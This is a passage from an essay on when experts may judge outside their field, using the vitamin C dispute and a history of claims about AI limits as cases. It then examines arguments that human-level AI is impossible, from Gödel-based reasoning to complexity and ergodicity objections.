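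The first two defences are stronger for some exclusion arguments than Ballantyne's general discussion suggests. He accepts the first when the other field assumes that a known scientific law is false, so it covers a physicist who rejects a perpetual motion machine without studying its gears. The second defence covers the same case.

But many exclusion arguments take their principle from one field and their description of the world from another. The theory of heat belongs to physics, while what lies inside the Earth is partly a matter for geology. Whether the principle covers the case is then a hybrid question, even if the principle is beyond dispute. The third premise tends to fail here, and the specialist who knows the principle best may be the least able to see the failure. Ballantyne's conditional form would help, since a physicist in 1862 could soundly say that if the Earth cools only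 by conduction, it is less than 400 million years old.

### Objections and disputed boundaries

Ballantyne's principle applies to people who recognise that they are trespassing, but most of the people in his examples didn't. In *What's Wrong with Epistemic Trespassing?* (2022), Joshua DiPaolo argues that the fault is abuse of authority, which doesn't depend on whether the expert notices. Audiences trust experts because of their achievements, and trespassers use that trust in fields where they haven't earned it. This explains why Pauling's advice about vitamins was worse than the same advice from a neighbour, and why a remark that would be harmless in a seminar can be irresponsible on television. But whether an expert has abused the audience's trust doesn't settle whether the expert is right, so anyone deciding whether to believe a verdict still has to ask about the expert's evidence and skills.

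Jamie Carlin Watson argues in *Epistemic Neighbors* (2022) that crossing into another field is legitimate more often than Ballantyne allows. Fields overlap, so an expert in one may already have much of the expertise that a question in a neighbouring field requires.

The dinosaur extinction is a good test of both views. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter, and the nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that a thin clay layer from the time of the extinction contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres across had caused the extinction. Many palaeontologists objected, and some complained that the physicists knew almost nothing about how animals live and die out. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age and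 size in Mexico, and most researchers now accept that the impact was at least a major cause.

Excluding physicists would have delayed the answer, which supports Watson. But Luis Alvarez worked with others, as Ballantyne recommends. Ballantyne suggests that trespassers can get something like a legal right of way by having colleagues from the other field test their answers. He and Watson differ less in practice than they seem to, since both would have allowed the Alvarez group to publish but not excused a physicist who ignored the fossils.

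Deciding who sets a field's boundaries is a harder problem. Ballantyne admits that boundaries are blurred and that people accused of trespassing often deny it. McGinn told his critics that the psychologists' experiments did not matter because his book's main question belonged to philosophy alone. Dawkins doubts that philosophers of religion have any expertise that scientists lack. If each field could draw its own boundary, astrologers could dismiss astronomers as trespassers. Ballantyne grants that astrologers have evidence and skills he lacks, but thinks he can ignore these because they don't form a reliable method. Always leaving the decision to outsiders, however, would let arrogant ones dismiss any field's expertise.

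For each premise of an argument, we can ask what observation would show it to be false and who knows how to make that observation. Geophysicists who rejected continental drift could calculate the forces Wegener had proposed better than anyone else. But matching rocks and fossils across an ocean took other skills, and so did finding out whether land bridges had ever existed. We can see which part of the verdict each group could support without deciding whether drift was a geophysical question.

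### How a layperson can compare experts

Most people have to choose between experts without being able to judge the evidence themselves. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes five kinds of evidence they can use: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each side, what independent assessors think of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

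The dispute over vitamin C and cancer is an example. In 1976 Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took about ten grams a day had lived, on average, more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients from hospital records. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota then ran two trials in which patients were chosen at random to receive the vitamin, and neither they nor their doctors knew who had received it. The results, published in 1979 and 1985, showed no benefit in either trial. Suppose someone without medical training had to decide in 1985 whom to believe.

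*Arguments.* A layperson may not be able to tell whether a medical argument is correct, but can often see whether one side has answered the other. Pauling objected to the first trial because most of the patients had already had chemotherapy, which he thought had damaged their ability to respond. The Mayo doctors ran the second trial on patients who had never had it. Pauling then objected that they had stopped the vitamin too soon. This exchange favours the Mayo doctors, because they had met his first objection with new evidence, while he had not answered the main criticism of his own study, that Cameron's patients and those in the records might have differed from the start.

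Most cancer specialists sided with the Mayo Clinic, but Goldman warns that the number of experts who agree matters only if they have formed their opinions at least partly independently. A thousand followers who repeat whatever their teacher says add nothing to the teacher's word. Many of the specialists were relying on the same two Mayo trials, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than their number suggests. It still carried some weight, because they knew how to judge a trial and could have objected if they had found a fault.

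Few of Pauling's opponents had honours comparable to his two Nobel Prizes, but neither prize was for medicine. The people who awarded them had not judged his ability to test treatments on patients, which was what the Mayo doctors had trained and worked in.

*Interests.* Ballantyne reports that makers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's public campaign and made fortunes from sales. Doctors also had reputations and established treatments to protect, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Since both sides had something to gain, a layperson should give this test less weight than the trials, in which neither side could choose who got the vitamin.

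*Past record.* Goldman points out that laypeople can sometimes check a prediction they could never have made. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer named. Pauling had been right about chemical bonds and the structure of proteins, and wrong about the structure of DNA, which he thought had three strands. None of this is much evidence of his skill in testing treatments. His most relevant prediction, that patients who took vitamin C would live longer than those who didn't, had failed in two controlled trials.

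Three of the tests favour the Mayo doctors, and the other two give Pauling little support. A layperson in 1985 should have believed that ten grams a day by mouth did not help patients with advanced cancer. But Cameron had usually started his patients on intravenous vitamin C, which the Mayo trials had not tested. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health later showed that this method produces far higher concentrations in the blood than any dose by mouth, though small trials since then have not established it as a treatment. The layperson would have picked the more reliable experts, but could still have wrongly concluded that the Mayo trials ruled out vitamin C given by any method.

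## What became of claims that machines could not do particular tasks?

Doctors could test Pauling's claim about vitamin C because it predicted something they could measure. Some claims about the limits of computers are just as testable. They name a task, such as translating a certain sentence or playing amateur chess, and anyone can check later whether a machine does it. Specialists have made such claims since about 1960, often in reply to others who promised that machines would soon do these tasks.

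### Translation

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. It used only 250 words and six grammar rules, but Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that it raised expectations of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in Jerusalem, came to regard that hope as an illusion. His *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) built its case on a short story about Little John, who looks for his toy box and is very happy when he finally finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

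A pen can be something to write with or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have different words for the two. Bar-Hillel's argument has four steps:

1. To translate the sentence, one must know which kind of pen it means.
2. Grammar and the neighbouring words don't settle this. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.
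3. A computer doesn't have such knowledge. Supplying it would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical".
4. Therefore "no existing or imaginable program" can choose the right meaning, except by a special rule that would fail on the next example.

Bar-Hillel defended the third step by arguing that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them. He accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but said nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw them when a person would.

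The first two steps were correct. The third assumed that people would have to write the knowledge down as facts and rules. Bar-Hillel had considered one alternative. In 1949, the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that looking at enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would make its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the paper to which the demonstration was an appendix, he also criticised colleagues who expected too much from statistics.

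Today's *language models* are much closer to Weaver's idea than to an encyclopedia. A language model is a neural network, a large set of numbers that a computer adjusts to better predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. People write about putting toys in boxes, babies in playpens and pens in pockets, and a network predicts such sentences better if its numbers reflect the sizes of these things. Nobody has to enter the fact that playpens are larger than toy boxes.

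Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, later designed a test of similar puzzles. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, the machine must decide what "it" refers to. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58 per cent right. By 2019 language models scored about 90 per cent on the standard set of 273 puzzles. The leading models of 2026 easily interpret "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's example.

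Bar-Hillel's wider verdict is harder to judge because its scope varied. He sometimes said only that fully automatic high-quality translation would not come in the foreseeable future, but elsewhere he said that a few per cent of the problem would stay beyond every conceivable effort. Bar-Hillel (1962) also predicted that unaided machines "will never approach" qualified human translators. Experience supported him for decades, and a later article, *Limitations of Computers as Translators*, reported that most people in the field had come to agree that the goal was impossible. Language models now often approach professional quality on ordinary prose in widely used languages, so the 1962 prediction has failed. But they still make serious mistakes, especially in languages with little written material, and publishers and courts still pay people to check their work. No machine has met Bar-Hillel's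 strictest standard, which was that its translations never need such checking.

### Perceptrons

The neural networks behind these models had once seemed to be a dead end. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, a machine that learned to classify images. In its simplest form it asks a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about an image, each concerning a limited number of points, and scores the answers φ₁, φ₂ and so on as 1 or 0. It then answers "yes" if

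w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ > θ

The machine learns by adjusting its weights w and threshold θ. In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied what such a machine can compute.

Their best-known example is *parity*, the task of saying whether the number of black points is odd. With two points this is the same as "exclusive or" (XOR), meaning one or the other but not both. Suppose each question concerns a single point, with 1 for black and 0 for white. The perceptron must then satisfy four conditions:

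- Neither point is black, so the answer is no: 0 ≤ θ.
- Only the first is black, so the answer is yes: w₁ > θ.
- Only the second is black, so the answer is yes: w₂ > θ.
- Both are black, so the answer is no: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

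The general theorem covers images of any size. Suppose an image has n points and no question concerns more than k of them. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so we can average the weighted sum over every rearrangement of the points and still get the correct answer. That average is a polynomial of degree k or less in m, the number of black points. As m goes from 0 to n, the correct answer switches between no and yes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times and have a degree of at least n. At least one question must therefore concern every point in the image, which defeats the purpose of combining simple local questions.

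These proofs apply to machines with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves XOR. One unit detects whether at least one point is black, another detects whether both are, and a third turns on if the first is on and the second is off. Researchers had known since the 1940s that layered networks could compute any such function, but they lacked a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers, and wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important problem.

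Many people later treated the judgement as part of the theorem. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes the training of multilayer networks as a "reverse salient", a lagging part that holds back a whole technology. In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official history, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from the rise of *symbolic AI*, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Symbolic AI had by then gained funding and authority. Researchers closer to the work could still interpret the results in different ways. Papert (1988) complained that in the standard history he had been cast in a romantic story that sounded like a fairy tale.

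In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called *backpropagation*. They replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so they could calculate how a small change to any weight in any layer would affect the error. Their networks learned XOR and parity. Nearly all leading AI systems in 2026 are many-layered networks trained this way. The 1969 theorem is still true, but like von Neumann's, it did not cover the machines that people used it to dismiss.

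### Dreyfus and Papert

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, drew a much broader conclusion about digital computers. Brey (2001) reports that RAND, an American research organisation, recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists who had some early success and then spent centuries failing to make gold.

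One of Dreyfus's arguments concerned betting on horses. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past races. But it might also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, and there is no complete list of such facts. A program could never finish examining every possibly relevant fact, and if it used a fixed list, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. A programmer could add a second program to pick out the relevant facts, but it would have the same problem. People avoid this problem, he thought, because they keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention without spelling them out.

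He concluded that digital computers could handle simple formal tasks like checkers, chess only to a small extent, and everyday language or varied patterns not at all. Progress on the last two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He thought existing programs were already close to the limit, citing as evidence that no chess program could "play even amateur chess".

*The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) describes a chess game that Papert arranged between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT. The program won soundly, and a newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beside Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That was a fair defence of the remark, but Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had used it to support his claim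 about where the limit lay. If that kind of evidence could mislead him about chess within two years, it was not a reliable guide to the limits on anything else.

Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could work, and of ignoring quantities. Chess and checkers, for example, differ in degree, with about 30 legal moves in a chess position and about seven in a checkers position. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity might do.

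Dreyfus was nevertheless right about an important weakness of rule-based programs. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" from thousands of handwritten rules, but they often failed on cases slightly outside those rules. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge. His team entered millions of statements over several decades, but Cyc never came close to a person's everyday understanding. Progress with language and images came mainly from neural networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus had said that people usually learn such skills this way, without following rules.

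But these networks run on digital computers. Dreyfus assumed that a machine which stores everything as definite symbols can only process definite facts. Papert had already answered that a symbol can be definite even when what it represents is not. For example, a network can store exact numbers that together represent a vague similarity between two faces. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, says that neural networks outperform people in games, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four areas Dreyfus surveyed. This is true of chess, but the claim is too broad for translation.

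### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the main funder of scientific research in British universities asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI. He described his report as a lay person's view after two months of study. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) blamed the field's disappointments mostly on the *combinatorial explosion*, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger.

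If each chess position has 30 legal moves, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Each extra move multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further. Lighthill thought that the same growth would cancel most of the benefit of faster computers in proving theorems, and would make it impossible to extend conversation programs beyond a tabletop of toy blocks.

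He also thought that recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach" and that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Machines that improved by hearing more speakers seemed feasible to him only for vocabularies about as small as the ten digits. In his view, the best chess programs played like an experienced amateur, and a general-purpose program seemed as remote as ever.

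John McCarthy, another founder of the field, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was finding ways to reduce it. One such method, alpha-beta pruning, skips a line of play once the program can tell that the opponent would never allow it. If the program considers the best moves first, pruning reduces the number of sequences it must examine from 729 million to about 54,000 without changing its choice of move.

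The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, but it limits only programs that search through the combinations. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by combining pruning with very fast hardware. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the leading conventional program and still beat it. It chose which moves to examine using a neural network that it had trained by playing against itself. Lighthill had noted that nobody then considered learning programs applicable to chess. Banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s, and phones now transcribe ordinary speech.

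But Lighthill also reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that learned from a large body of knowledge "in the 20th century", and this proved correct. He declined to speculate about anything after 2000. The online edition of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) includes replies from other scientists, and its introduction blames the report for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade.

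### Predictions about language models

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks that read cheques, doubted language models but not neural networks in general. In January 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he gave the example on Lex Fridman's podcast of an object on a table, which moves when you push the table. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to mention. He said that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", was "never going to learn about this".

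LeCun's argument works only if no text contains the information and a model can learn only what its text contains. The first premise may be true if "contains" means "states outright". But people often write about carrying drinks on trays, pushing loaded trolleys and spilling things by knocking tables, and a model can combine such descriptions. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT, which was built on a model OpenAI had trained on text, usually answered questions like his correctly.

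One question is a weak test, especially after people have discussed it online and the discussion has become training data. Better evidence came in 2020, when OpenAI tested GPT-3, an earlier text-only model, on questions about which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal. GPT-3 got about 81 per cent right without seeing any worked examples. People score about 95 per cent, and guessing would give 50. OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have leaked into the training text, but leaks are unlikely to account for the whole result. The success of today's models is weaker evidence about LeCun's claim, because developers now train most of them on images as well. It also doesn't show that a robot can clear a table, which is closer to the kind of physical skill that interests LeCun.

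In March 2023 the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the *New York Times*, that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". For example, they said such programs might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that other people can't reason with him. They thought a program might make this mistake by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something or other.

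Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT within days, and it gave the correct meaning. The prediction was hedged with "may well", so one correct answer doesn't strictly refute it, but it does undermine the example. The essay also said that a real explanation of a falling apple includes what *would* happen in other cases and why, and that language models can't explain things this way. Models readily produce such explanations. Anyone who replies that the models don't understand these explanations is making a different claim, and needs to say what test would settle it.

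A third claim was easier to test properly. The essay said that such programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", including languages that humans could and could not learn. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on altered versions of it. One version put a grammatical marker exactly four words after each verb, which no human language is known to do. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered versions. This counts against the claim, but not decisively, because Imry Ziv and colleagues ran similar tests with more languages in 2025 and found that the models did not reliably separate possible languages from impossible ones.

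### Failed promises

People who promised rapid progress have a record at least as poor. The table lists some of their forecasts.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra |
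| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | 1967 | This has not happened |
| Gelernter, 1960: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | They did not |
| Simon, 1965: machines will be capable of "any work a man can do" | 1985 | They were still not capable of this in 2026 |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals still employ and train radiologists |

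Simon also forecast in 1957 that within ten years a computer would write music that critics took seriously, but whether and when that happened depends on which critics one counts.

Simon had some evidence for his optimism. By 1957 he and his colleagues had a program that could prove 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. A year later they wrote that reaching their goals would require "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. But the problems programs had already solved were the easy ones. Bar-Hillel had described this mistake in translation research, where people who had solved 80 per cent of a problem expected the rest to take a quarter of the effort they had already spent. He thought it would take many times more.

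McCarthy acknowledged a second cause. Every few years, he wrote, someone invented a general scheme and believed it could handle any problem once people supplied the relevant knowledge. If one of these schemes had worked, the forecasts might have come true. He had also bet £250 on computer chess, and lost in 1978 when the chess master David Levy beat the best program available.

Simon's 1965 forecast was the most ambitious and failed most completely. It covered every kind of work, including nursing and plumbing, so success at chess and logic was very weak evidence for it. Hinton's forecast was narrower: he told an audience that people should stop training radiologists because networks would soon read scans better than doctors. Networks now match specialists on some kinds of scan, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and deal with unusual cases. Hinton said in 2025 that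 he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

### Tasks, methods and dates

Claims that a machine could never do a particular task have mostly failed. None of the critics had a principle that limited the result itself, as conservation of energy limits an engine's output. They had good objections to the methods they knew, but had to assume that nobody would find another. People could already do these tasks, so the critics also needed a reason why a machine could not.

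Claims that a particular method couldn't do a task held up better. Perceptrons with one layer still can't compute parity from local features, handwritten rules still can't capture common sense, and undirected search still runs into the combinatorial explosion. But some claims about methods also failed. LeCun's claim about training on text relied on his impression of what text contains, and it was wrong. Minsky and Papert proved their claim for perceptrons with one layer, but they relied on intuition for those with several, and that intuition was wrong too.

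Predictions of when machines would do particular tasks have been both too early and too late. The early optimists expected advances within ten or twenty years that took forty or more, and Lighthill and Dreyfus were closer to the truth on those questions. But in 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress on AI tests.

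These cases can't establish a failure rate, because people remember them for the same reasons they remember Clarke's. They also show how easily people can draw conclusions broader than their evidence. Dreyfus wrote about the chess programs of 1965 and drew a conclusion about every digital computer, while Simon used his successes with logic puzzles to make a forecast about all human work.

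## Do the arguments that human-level AI is impossible succeed?

Critics of AI have also argued that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human intellectual abilities, is impossible, without naming a particular task that computers will never do. Several of their arguments start from a theorem, so the principle itself is rarely in doubt. The remaining questions are whether the theorem applies to minds and machines (the third premise of an exclusion argument) and whether engineers could reach the same result some other way (the fourth).

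### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about *formal systems*. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer can list its theorems one by one. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, F could also prove that G is provable in F, and therefore that G is false. F would then be *inconsistent*, because it would prove both a statement and its denial. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

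In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas used this to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose a machine could do all the mathematics that a person can. The statements it produced would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, the machine cannot produce G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine is equal to a human mind.

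The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists it among the main challenges to the view that thinking is computation.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam already pointed out the mistake in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. The person can establish G itself, which the machine cannot, only by also knowing that F is consistent. That may be easy for a simple F, but the F in Lucas's argument has to include everything the person can prove. To know that this F is consistent, the person would have to know that their own mathematical reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

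People can't establish that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. Gödel also proved a second theorem, that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. So if our reasoning followed a formal system, we would expect to be unable to prove that system consistent, as we are now.

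Penrose replied that mathematicians make mistakes but can correct them, and that the methods they accept on reflection are sound. He also offered a new version of the argument, in which someone supposes "I am the formal system F", infers that F is sound because their own reasoning is, and arrives at a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming we can know our own reasoning to be sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines, so we should reject it rather than the idea that we are machines.

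AGI doesn't have to be infallible. Alan Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects some of them, as mathematicians do. Being unable to assert one particular truth also doesn't show a lack of intelligence. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated this with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't show that they are more intelligent than Lucas.

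Even if Penrose were right, he would have ruled out human-level AI only on computers. He concluded that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and suggested looking for them in quantum effects inside neurons. If such processes exist, engineers might be able to build a different kind of machine that uses them.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a more recent theorem to support a more limited claim. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so some program could in principle produce human behaviour, though they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They argue that nobody can find such a program in a realistic amount of time by *machine learning*, in which a computer adjusts a program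 to fit examples.

Their paper imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has these parts:

- A situation s is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour b is another string. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
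- Dr Ingenia can collect as many examples (s, b) as she likes from a distribution D, which describes how people behave.
- She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that does better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If one behaviour in a hundred would be human-like, choosing at random would succeed 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a program that behaved like a person 1.01 per cent of the time would pass. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

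Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is *intractable*, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a millisecond, but 2ⁿ steps would take it about 40 trillion years.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given an assumption about hard problems that nearly all experts accept. The rest of the proof has four steps:

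1. Suppose there is a fast method M for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on new examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, almost certainly none does. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M does not exist.

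Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the second step. M was a method for learning from human behaviour, but the examples in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, such as a cryptographic function designed to look random. M might fail on those examples and still learn very well from human behaviour, so its failure would not show that M does not exist.

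We could repair the proof by requiring M to learn from every such distribution. But that task is much harder than Dr Ingenia's, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that nobody can do it efficiently. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are hard in general, even though some of them have a structure that makes them easy.

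He also shows that the proof would rule out things that already exist. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step of the proof stays the same, yet neural networks have classified these photographs successfully since 2012. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

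Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a detailed answer, but they could answer with a claim from their paper, that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour might include examples as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance.

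Guerzhoy considers this defence and doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. When they do carry out a long one, they write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. Removing the steps could make learning impossible, but for uninteresting reasons. Nobody can predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, and failing to do so doesn't make a person or a machine unintelligent.

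Real learning methods also have *inductive biases*, built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. The first networks to do well on ImageNet, for example, applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs. Children seem to have biases that suit human behaviour, because they learn to talk and act like the people around them from far fewer examples than a blind search would need. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find biases good enough for AGI, and he does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable.

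The theorem is therefore true, but nobody has shown that it applies to human behaviour, so the argument fails at the third premise. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because AI-by-Learning requires a program that behaves as people do, whereas AGI only has to be able to do what people can do. AlphaZero, for example, became far better at chess than people without any examples of human play.

### Complex systems and missing models

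The philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe claim that AGI is impossible by any method that runs on a computer. University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, which announced their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In another article about the book, the University at Buffalo reports that they think nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate their argument and answer its critics. It runs as follows:

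1. Human intelligence comes from a *complex system*, the human body in its surroundings. Such a system constantly exchanges energy with the world, its parts affect one another, and its behaviour changes with context.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

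They support the second step with the idea of *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases together. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Heads multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a gambler who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

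After 100 rounds, gamblers who each started with £100 have about £13,150 on average, but the typical gambler has about 52 pence. A few very lucky people hold nearly all the money. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge a typical gambler's result.

Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training reduces a system's average error on n examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

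where f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average is a good guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. People and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on their history, so Landgrebe and Smith argue that future cases will always include some that the examples did not represent. Even excellent results in training then guarantee nothing about later performance.

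But the lack of a guarantee does not show that the system will fail, and non-ergodicity alone does not stop a computer from acting sensibly. A program can easily calculate the effect of staking only a quarter of the gambler's wealth each round. Heads then multiplies that wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One of each multiplies it by 1.0125, so the typical gambler now gains about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.

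People face the same changing world, with brains that past experience has shaped. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. They also call themselves strict materialists, so they agree that a physical system does this. They therefore need a reason why a machine couldn't do the same, and the one they give is that a machine has to run a model.

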